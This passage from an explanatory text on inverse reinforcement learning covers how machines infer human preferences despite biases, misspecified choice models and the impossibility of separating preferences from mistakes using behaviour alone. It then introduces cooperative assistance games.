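| Meal 6, doughnut 10, does not discount | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2% |

The machine is now 95 per cent sure that Alice discounts hyperbolically and 72 per cent sure that she prefers the meal.

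If the machine's model treats her as noisily rational and leaves out discounting, only the last two rows apply. Each requires exactly one slip, so the odds stay even no matter how many evenings she does the same thing. The machine does much worse if its data show only what she eats, as a payment app's would. Each doughnut then multiplies the odds that she prefers doughnuts by e⁴, about 55, so after two evenings they are about 3,000 to one. If the model includes her hyperbolic discounting, the doughnut alone is almost no evidence of her preference, because she would probably eat it at the door whichever food she preferred. Tea was uninformative in the same way when the coffee machine was broken.

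Evans and colleagues' program covers many more hypotheses. Each one combines the values of the restaurants, the walker's beliefs about which are open, the strength of discounting, the amount of noise, and whether the walker is Naive, Sophisticated or free of discounting. The program computes a posterior over whole combinations, so it can represent links between their parts. For example, if Beth's long route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been heading there because she thought it was open. The program therefore gives noodles a high value in the combinations where she believes the shop is open. In the other combinations, her route gives no evidence about how much she values noodles.

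### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues then tested whether people interpreted the same walks in the same way. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

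The second experiment left out the earlier walks and did not tell the judges that the walker knew which places were open. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. The program and the judges agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, but temptation now ranked below false beliefs and plain preferences. For example, Alice might not have known about the nearer doughnut shop, or might have liked the second one better. Temptation did less well because it fits only a narrow range of values. In the example above, if a doughnut is worth 6, the meal must be worth more than 9 for Alice to plan it and less than 18 for her to give in.

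In the third experiment, 50 people saw one walker eat doughnuts twice and reach the café once, by taking Beth's detour. The program calculated a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants also thought so. A version of the program that did not model time-inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

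This last result is weaker than it looks. The judges' 54 per cent has a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges also does not establish accuracy, because Alice is a figure on a grid and has no real preferences to check. Evans and colleagues name a better standard of comparison and more realistic settings as priorities for later work.

They also had to decide what counts as Alice's preference. They chose the undiscounted values, 10 and 6, though Alice might disagree when she is at the shop door. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefits 30, each one step after the last. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3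 = 1, so they join. After joining, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Any non-exponential discounting can produce such reversals, which leave more than one reasonable definition of the best policy. Skalse and Abate proved that IRL generally cannot recover enough about these people's rewards to identify the correct optimal policy. Their theorem is about inference from behaviour alone, so a good prior or another source of evidence could still narrow the answer.

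### What a wrong choice model costs

No choice model will ever be exactly right, so it matters which errors do harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed unlimited data and called a choice model robust to an error if the inferred rewards are still certain to have the same optimal policies as the true ones. The noisily rational model is robust in this sense as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the exact probabilities. A model that assumes perfect rationality is not robust to any error.

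Alice fails even the forgiving test, because at the door her most likely action is the one she values less. Skalse and Abate also tried a stricter test, in which the inferred rewards must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. The noisily rational model passes this test only if it is correct in everything except possibly the value of β. In the example with two cups of tea, a wrong β made the machine overconfident, but with unlimited data it only rescales the inferred rewards.

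None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. This is a problem because economists' estimates of how people discount vary widely. The 2022 paper left open how much damage a small error in the discount factor does, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that it can cause large errors in the inferred reward function. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

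The proof uses potential-based shaping, the bonuses that cancel along every route. Suppose a walker has a discount factor of 0.9, the machine assumes 0.89, and the walker values a direct path 5 units more than one through a park. Now add a "deposit" to the park path, so that the walker loses 890 units of reward on entering and gets back 1,000 one step later. At 0.89 the deposit is worth −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, so behaviour cannot show the machine whether the deposit belongs in the reward function. At 0.9 it is worth 10, enough to make the park path look better. If the machine's discount factor were off by only 0.0001, a deposit a hundred times larger would have the same effect.

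Nobody has preferences like that about a park, so the theorem has limited implications for practice. Skalse and Abate required the guarantee to hold for every possible reward function, so a single contrived pair can break it. They point out that a machine might avoid the problem by considering only plausible rewards, provided the true one is among them. A prior that favours small rewards, like the Laplace prior in Bayesian IRL, would make an 890-unit deposit very improbable.

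Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour itself, such as those from watching someone for a limited time. Someone who very slightly prefers tea behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers coffee, yet the two have opposite preferences. Excluding small reward functions does not help, because a reward function can contain large numbers that almost cancel.

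Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied machines that pick the single reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Their first theorem is negative. When actions are continuous, like steering angles, then for any set of observations there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the machine's model, but whose rewards the machine gets badly wrong. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by changing the probabilities only at the exact angles in the data, which no real bias would do.

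Their second theorem rules out such constructions:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the choice model

The average is over the situations the person encounters, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Halving the model's error halves the bound. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it does not become more attractive again as that reward rises further. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. In tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with data from real players, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the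 inferred rewards.

Skalse and Abate object to the way this theorem measures error, because two reward functions can be numerically close but imply opposite preferences. For example, both might give coffee 0, while one gives tea 0.01 and the other gives tea −0.01. The theorem also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true. Hong and colleagues admit that this assumption is strong, and they found a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. Neither set of theorems establishes how large the damage typically is, so experiments are needed to measure it.

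*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases, in random decision problems and in a driving task, and inferred their rewards twice, once using the correct model of the bias and once assuming that everyone was noisily rational. The wrong assumption made the inferred rewards less accurate, and this effect was far larger than the differences between biases. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further off. An algorithm that assumes they saw both will wrongly infer that the nearby reward is not much smaller.

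With the correct model, some irrational people revealed more about their rewards than rational ones did. For example, a rational walker who passes the doughnut shop and eats at the café reveals only that the meal is worth more than the doughnut, while Alice's failure reveals that the meal is worth between one and a half and three times as much. However, the simulations gave the machine the type and degree of each bias, which is information no machine has about a real person.

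Mistakes can also be informative when people are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. A machine can then find the best option by predicting that the viewer's last choice was the best one. Its total loss is at most 1 more than the viewer's. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer likes the other genres, because someone who always watches thrillers gives no evidence of whether they prefer comedies to documentaries.

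Abdel Sadek and colleagues then consider a viewer who becomes noisily rational over time. This viewer keeps watching the occasional comedy, at a rate that reflects how much they like them, so a tally of their choices is enough to estimate all the values. The machine needs β and the sum of the values in advance. The results are theorems, and the researchers have not tested them on people.

### Where better choice models might come from

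Psychologists have catalogued many of the shortcuts people use when they decide. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a choice model around them. Their participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the model, a person first edits each fact about a patient, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then adds up the results:

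P(choose patient x over patient y) = σ( Σ [hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(yᵢ)] )

Here xᵢ is the i-th fact about patient x, hᵢ is the editing rule for that fact, and σ turns the total into a probability. The researchers derived this form from a few axioms, one of which is that the order in which the patients appear should not matter. A more flexible version lets one fact change how the person edits another.

According to the model, one participant cared far more about whether a patient had one dependent rather than none than about whether they had two rather than one. The years of life a transplant would add mattered only for patients without dependents. The model predicted 78 per cent of this participant's choices, compared with 76 per cent for logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight. Its average accuracy across participants was 90 per cent in both studies, compared with 90 and 89 per cent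 for logistic regression, so predictive accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer it. The better evidence is that it largely recovered the rules used by simulated decision-makers, where the researchers knew the right answer. Even a correct rule doesn't settle what the participant values, because someone who ignores the second dependent may think that a second dependent shouldn't count or may just be saving effort.

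Other researchers use language models to supply the hypotheses. In what cognitive scientists call Bayesian inverse planning, a computer infers people's goals using Bayes' rule and a model of how people plan. Someone normally has to list the possible goals in advance, and the computer has to work out a plan for each. In a system called AutoToM, a language model proposes the beliefs and goals instead. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares AutoToM with its own method, ROTE, in which a language model writes short Python programs that might explain what someone is doing. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the programs by how well they predict each observed action, with some allowance for noise.

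Jha and colleagues asked ten people to carry out ten routines in a grid world, such as patrolling it or moving blocks of one colour. ROTE predicted their next actions more accurately than AutoToM and about as accurately as human observers, although the observers did better on some of the goal-directed tasks. But ROTE predicts only people's actions and not their goals. For example, the program "walk towards the café, and go in if you pass a doughnut shop" would predict Alice's actions perfectly, but a machine could not use it to work out where she would like to have dinner.

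Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, still infer a person's goal but replace the choice model with a language model. A person and a robot build a block structure together, and each sees only their own side of the target. For each target the person might have, the language model suggests what they would probably do and rates how well this matches what they did. The robot uses these ratings as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. In a pilot study of only five graduate students, pairs with this robot needed fewer steps than pairs whose robot made no such inference, and participants trusted this robot more. The experimenters assigned each participant a goal, so the study did not test whether the robot could infer what people value.

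Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards without a choice model. For each demonstrator, the builders set an upper limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of optimal. The machine keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. The researchers tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts and demonstrators who each knew only one of them. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. For maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to give high rewards to the places people visit often, even if they go there by mistake.

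If a stated limit is too strict, the method can eliminate the true reward function. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when nobody knows them. For Alice, somebody would have to say how much she loses by eating doughnuts, which is hard to do without already knowing what she values.

A machine might instead learn people's biases from data, along with their rewards. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this by training a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, the process that turns rewards into behaviour. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and replacing an exact planner with it lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The paper recommends combining learning from data with what psychologists already know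 about human biases. Better networks could reduce the loss from approximate planning, but researchers would still need to assume something about people's biases, because behaviour alone provably cannot separate a person's biases from their preferences.

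## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Suppose someone takes cake rather than salad at lunch every day. They may like cake and choose well, dislike cake and always choose badly, or want neither and take the cake out of habit. All three explanations predict cake every day, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged however many lunches a machine observes.

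Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour gives no reason to dismiss the second explanation, although most people would do so immediately. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations gives no reason to dismiss it.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their theorem divides the explanation of behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. A pair (p, R) is a decomposition of a policy π if

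p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has a full description of the environment and of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. It can therefore predict the person's behaviour perfectly, and further observation would add no information.

The theorem is that, for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner returns π when given R. The proof uses the planner p that returns π for every reward function, so p(R) = π.

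In the lunch example, the person may prefer cake, prefer salad or have no preference. A planner assigns either cake or salad to each of these three cases, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 pairs of a planner and a preference. Seeing the person take cake eliminates 12 pairs and leaves four for each preference. If the machine initially assigns equal probability to all eight planners under each preference, this observation doesn't change the probability of any preference.

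Someone who maximises a reward function R and someone who minimises −R act identically in every environment, so observing them in more environments cannot tell us which one we are watching. This ambiguity is worse than the one from reward shaping, which we can largely remove by observing the person in a suitably different environment.

### How much a machine could lose

Regret is the value a machine loses by following its policy instead of the best policy for the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies machines whose own reward signal may be false. Whatever policy the machine follows,

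its worst-case regret ≥ ½ × the largest regret possible

Here "worst-case" means under whichever reward function makes the machine's regret largest, and "possible" covers every policy and every reward function.

Suppose a machine orders the person's lunch for ten days, choosing cake or salad each day. The lunch they prefer is worth 1 and the other 0. If the machine orders cake k times, its regret is 10 − k if they prefer cake and k if they prefer salad. These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. The general proof works the same way. Every reward function has a mirror image that swaps good and bad. For the reward function with the largest gap between the machine's best and worst possible results, the machine's regrets under that function and its mirror image add up to the largest regret possible, so at least one is half that or more.

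The bound assumes that every reward function remains possible, including all the mirror images. A builder who is sure that people would rather eat than starve has already excluded some mirror images, so the bound no longer applies as stated. The bound also describes the worst case without giving its probability.

Even strong assumptions may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also considers a machine that is told that at most two states in its environment report false rewards, but not which ones. The machine uses the reports as evidence and updates by Bayesian inference. With ten suspect states, it can still settle permanently in a state worth 0.1 when another is worth 1, because nothing it observes distinguishes a false report from a true one.

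### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. They then consider three "degenerate" pairs, which correspond to the three explanations of the cake.

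| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Likes cake and chooses well | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Dislikes cake and chooses as badly as possible | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Wants nothing and acts from habit | Follows the person's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

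The first pair looks sensible for someone who always eats cake, but it implies that Alice, who set out for the vegetarian café and went into the doughnut shop, wanted to do both and made no mistake. A machine with this reward function could only help people do what they were going to do anyway.

The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. A short program can turn any pair that explains a policy into the policy itself by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Short programs can also turn the policy into each degenerate pair. For the habit pair, the program only has to make a planner that returns the policy whatever the reward, and set every reward to zero. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy has 1,000,000 bits and each conversion program has 100. Then every pair that explains the policy needs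 at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100.

The true pair also has an opposite that is about as simple. For any planner p, define a planner −p that does with each reward function what p does with its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If (p, R) correctly describes a person, (−p, −R) explains their behaviour equally well but reverses all their preferences. It is also almost as simple, since it adds only two minus signs.

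Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair would probably already solve the whole problem. Their main evidence is how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such effect, which the degenerate pairs leave out.

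This is the weakest step, because the policy is complex too and already contains the effects of every bias. The shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might simulate what they want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it, in which case the true pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Nobody has ruled this out, although a human brain may well not divide neatly into a part that holds preferences and a part that plans. Even if it did, the opposite pair would still be nearly as simple as the true one.

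The argument also depends on the programming language, since the same program can be short in one language and long in another. Occam's razor would favour the true pair in a language designed to express that pair as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions described above are short. How to define a reasonable language in general is an open problem.

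This matters especially for the opposite pair. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the version without them is about 1,000 times more probable. But the wrong version could be shorter in a language that has a built-in command for minimising and none for maximising. The machine's conclusion about whether someone wants a thing or its opposite would then depend on which language the programmers chose.

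Other measures of simplicity are not obviously better. Penalising slow programs does not exclude the habit pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that other useless pairs would take their place, such as one in which the person acts from habit in some states and chooses perfectly in the rest.

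### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot get from observing behaviour. They describe their result as an instance of a problem raised by the philosopher David Hume, who argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without some further premise. In the same way, a reward function does not follow from facts about behaviour without a normative assumption.

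The parallel is not exact, because what a person wants may be a fact about them that can be found in their brain, even if not in their behaviour. But someone still has to decide which parts of the person's psychology count as wants and which as errors. If a smoker wishes to quit, treating the craving as an error and the wish as a preference is partly a judgement about which of the two deserves respect.

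People constantly make such judgements about each other, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions. A machine could in principle adopt the same ones. But this agreement has limits. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and what people say they value can change with the order of the questions. In one experiment on choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for the other.

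With a prior over planners, the machine can again infer preferences from behaviour. Suppose it starts with even odds between "prefers cake" and "prefers salad", and assigns a 90 per cent probability to the person always choosing what they prefer and 10 per cent to their always choosing the opposite. After one lunch of cake, it assigns a 90 per cent probability to the person preferring cake. After a thousand such lunches the probability is still 90 per cent, because it comes entirely from the prior. A machine that started with the two planners' probabilities reversed would assign 90 per cent to the person preferring salad. Both machines would predict every lunch equally well, so no number of lunches would reveal the second machine's error.

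The same problem arose when *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* used a neural network to learn simulated people's planners and rewards together. Assuming that people plan in the same way across similar tasks was not enough, because someone who minimises the opposite of their reward function also does so consistently. The researchers therefore tried first training the network to imitate a perfect planner, which amounts to assuming that people are close to rational. A machine that planned with the resulting reward functions got 86 per cent of the highest possible reward on average, compared with 3 per cent without this initial step. Yet the network without this step was better at predicting behaviour in new mazes, where it correctly predicted 72 per cent of a perfectly rational demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the other network.

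The researchers also gave the network people's true rewards in 7,000 tasks and had it infer them in 1,000 more. This raised the average to 90 per cent, but the method requires a way to find true rewards without inferring them from behaviour.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano explains why accurate prediction does not help separate preferences from mistakes. In the "easy" problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find only a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. A machine that reproduces human behaviour perfectly will do only as well as people do. To do better, it needs a way to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Scoring models by their accuracy does not provide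 one, because an accurate model reproduces the mistakes too. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

Christiano thinks preference inference can still be useful in a narrow task such as driving across a city, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. The difficulty arises in tasks like designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions have wide consequences and a machine might be expected to outperform them. Progress in cognitive science might provide the missing model of error, but he thinks scientists will more likely find that the question was not well defined.

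The theorem still applies when people are asked what they want, because speech is behaviour too. Someone who says "I wish I'd had the salad" may mean it or may say it after every lunch out of habit. If the machine assumes that people usually mean what they say, their statements become strong evidence of their preferences, but this is another normative assumption.

The theorem covers only what people do, so it does not apply to evidence about how they reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand whose opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently. The player matches Bob's bet. The player may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob will probably lose, or may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead the player to match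 the bet. If the player were a computer program, an observer could read its code to see whether it bets when its estimated chance of winning is above or below a half. But the observer would have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and the variables in a human brain are not labelled.

### When an agent's beliefs are hidden

Behaviour also depends on a person's beliefs. When researchers can assume the reward, they can use behaviour to learn about beliefs instead. In Rawat and Rust's example, a serving player receives a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

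In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine how much an agent's observed behaviour reveals about what it will do in a new environment. They write about AI systems, but their mathematics applies to any agent that acts on a causal model of the world. They assume that the agent always takes the action it expects to be best, that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was trained, and that the observer can see its rewards but not its causal model.

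Bellot and colleagues give an example in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and gets a reward of 1 if the patient does well. The patient's blood pressure also matters. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree completely about the original patients but disagree about the new ones.

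| Treatment | Chance of doing well, original patients (both models) | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model would prescribe B to the new patients and an AI with the second would prescribe A, although nothing in their earlier behaviour would distinguish them.

The data do limit how well each treatment could perform with the drug. Of the original patients, 40 per cent already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Half of these would do well on A and all of them on B, which contributes 0.2 to A's success rate and 0.4 to B's. Nobody has seen the other 60 per cent at this blood pressure, so each treatment might help all of them or none. A's success rate with the drug is therefore between 0.2 and 0.8, and B's is between 0.4 and 1. B's advantage over A could be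 anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. An observer could be sure that the AI will not prescribe A only if B's lead from the first group (0.2) were larger than the second group's share of patients (0.6).

Unlike in the lunch example, watching the agent in more environments can help, because each one may rule out some causal models. But Bellot and colleagues also proved that if the observer knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out either treatment. Behaviour also cannot establish whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that the same patient would have fared equally well in another group, because no observer sees what would have happened in that case.

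So far the observer has known what the AI values. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI with its own standard of health, which the observer cannot see. If at least 90 per cent of the patients the observer considers healthy are also healthy by the AI's standard, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two standards are related, the limit falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the AI's past behaviour gives no information about which treatment it will choose.

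## Assistance games: learning preferences while helping

In the models so far, the person acts and the machine watches. Teaching is usually more interactive. Someone who shows a new housemate how to make coffee will also show them where the spare beans are, and the housemate may ask what a button does or try making a cup. A machine that assumes people always act efficiently would misread this, because it is a slow way to get coffee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the teacher and the learner as two players in a cooperative game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

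An assistance game also avoids the simpler mistake of having the machine infer a person's reward function and adopt it as its own. If the person wanted coffee in the morning, such a machine would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the machine's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes.

### The rules of the game

The game has states, transition probabilities and a discount factor, like the decision problems described earlier, but now both players act. At each step they share one reward:

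R(s, aᴾ, aᴹ; θ)

Here s is the state, aᴾ is the person's action and aᴹ is the machine's. θ is what the person wants, which might be a single number, such as how much they prefer tea to coffee, or the complete plan of a house. At the start, θ is drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees the result. Each player then sees the state and the other's actions. The machine tries to maximise the total reward without seeing the reward itself. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that gives the highest expected total reward.

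In an assistance game, the person teaches and the machine learns when doing so helps, because a better-informed machine obtains more reward for both of them. The rules give no separate reward for teaching or learning.

Games with private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player's best action depends on everything the other may have seen. Here θ is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and the person a rule, such as "fill the teapot if you prefer tea, and wait if you prefer coffee". The person's action reveals something about θ, and the coordinator updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule.

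This turns the game into a decision problem for one agent with a partly hidden state, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A kitchen with 50 states and 4 possible preferences has 50 × 4 = 200 hidden states, however long the game lasts. In a general game with private information, the hidden state would also include what each player had seen so far, so the number of possibilities would grow exponentially with the number of steps. In an assistance game, the machine can act optimally using only the current state and the posterior over θ.

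### Paperclips and staples

In the main example, a person wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and at first the machine considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. An "expert" demonstrator, who considers only the value of their own two items, makes two staples. A machine that expects expert demonstrations can infer only that θ is below 0.5. The remaining values of θ average 0.25, so the machine makes 90 staples. If the person makes one of each, the machine infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each.

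| Person makes | Worth | Machine makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the machine's better-informed choice.

It is easy to work out when this is worthwhile. One of each leads to a total of 51 whatever θ is. Two staples lead to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ). So one of each is at least as good as two staples when

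92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, that is, θ ≥ 41/92

The same comparison with two paperclips gives θ ≤ 51/92. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554). An expert demonstrator would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

A machine that knows the person is teaching responds to each signal in the same way as before, so neither player can improve the result by changing strategy alone. The signal is almost as useful to the machine as seeing θ directly. A machine that could see θ would make 50 of each when θ was between 0.444 and 0.556, almost the same range as with teaching. But averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the expected total only from 69 to about 69.3, because for most values the expert's choice already gives the machine enough information.

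Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer advantage in a navigation task. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The rewards were weighted sums of 3 or 10 features, each based on the distance to a particular point, and the robot inferred the weights with maximum-entropy IRL. The teacher chose the route that maximised

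θ · f − η × ‖f_θ − f‖²

where f lists the route's feature totals and f_θ lists the totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with preferences θ. The number η sets how much reward the teacher gives up to make the route more informative.

In one example with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. The teacher visited both. Across 500 random reward functions, with 3 features and with 10, the robot had less regret and inferred more accurate rewards from the teacher than from the expert. It did best when it assumed that the person was moderately rational. If it assumed that the person was almost perfectly rational, many reward functions predicted the same route, so the teacher could not signal which was right. However, the teacher was a program that knew how the robot would interpret its route, and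 real people seldom know this.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A system that first learns a reward function and then acts on it has to decide when to stop learning. In an assistance game, the machine can learn and act at the same time. It treats asking questions and waiting as ordinary actions and compares their value with that of its other options.

If a guest wants either tea or coffee, the machine can ask which, as in the cocoa example. If the guest is already walking to the cupboard, it may be better to wait and see which jar they pick up. Meanwhile, the machine can boil the kettle, since both drinks need hot water. A system that had to identify the guest's preference before acting would start the kettle later. If there is no coffee in the house, the machine has no reason to ask, because the answer wouldn't change what it does.

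An assistant can also give advice and leave the decisions to the person. In simulations for *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an assistant that advised people did better than systems that first inferred a reward function and then took over the task. An assistant that inferred people's biases and accounted for them also did better than one that did not. A machine that is uncertain about a person's wishes can also have a reason to let them switch it off, as the next section explains.

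### Faster planning, and people who do not teach

The coordinator creates a new problem because it has to choose among an enormous number of rules for the person. If the person has 4 possible actions and there are 2 possible goals, there are 4² = 16 rules. The machine also has 4 actions, so the coordinator has 16 × 4 = 64 options at every step. With 10 possible goals, it has more than 4 million.

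*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to avoid this search. Planning works backwards from the end of the game, so at each step the planner has already computed how the machine would respond to each of the person's actions. The person knows θ, so they can work out which action is best. The planner computes that best action for each possible θ and ignores every other rule, which leaves only the machine's 4 actions to choose from. The same method works if the person is noisily rational, because the planner can use the probabilities of the person's actions instead of assuming the best one.

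They tested this on a cooking task in which the person and the robot prepare ingredients together and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one took less than half a second even with six.

The solutions include signals that nobody programmed. In one case, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, both of which contain meat and bread. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would be a poor choice for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the person doesn't want soup. With this strategy, the pair always made the right dish. When the person instead acted as if cooking alone and the robot inferred the recipe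 from that, they failed up to half the time.

A weakness of this strategy is that someone who does nothing because they are reading the recipe will get a sandwich. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged that the coordinator's solution assumes someone could program both players, which is impossible when one of them is a person. They left open how two independent players would arrive at compatible strategies.

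Malik and colleagues tested mismatched strategies by pairing simulated people with four robots, two of which expected the person to teach. When the person taught, the pairs made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time, even with occasional mistakes by the person. When the person did not teach, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time without mistakes and about 40 per cent with them. The person's behaviour mattered more than the robot's expectations. Even a robot that assumed the person was perfectly rational and cooking alone succeeded every time with a perfectly rational teacher, because the teacher's actions were clear enough anyway.

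In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with a virtual robot that expected teaching and another that did not. The first robot did clearly better only when there were five possible recipes, but 10 of the 12 preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". This suggests people may teach without much prompting. However, the experimenters had told the participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching, and most participants had a technical background.

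### Building houses with an unknown plan

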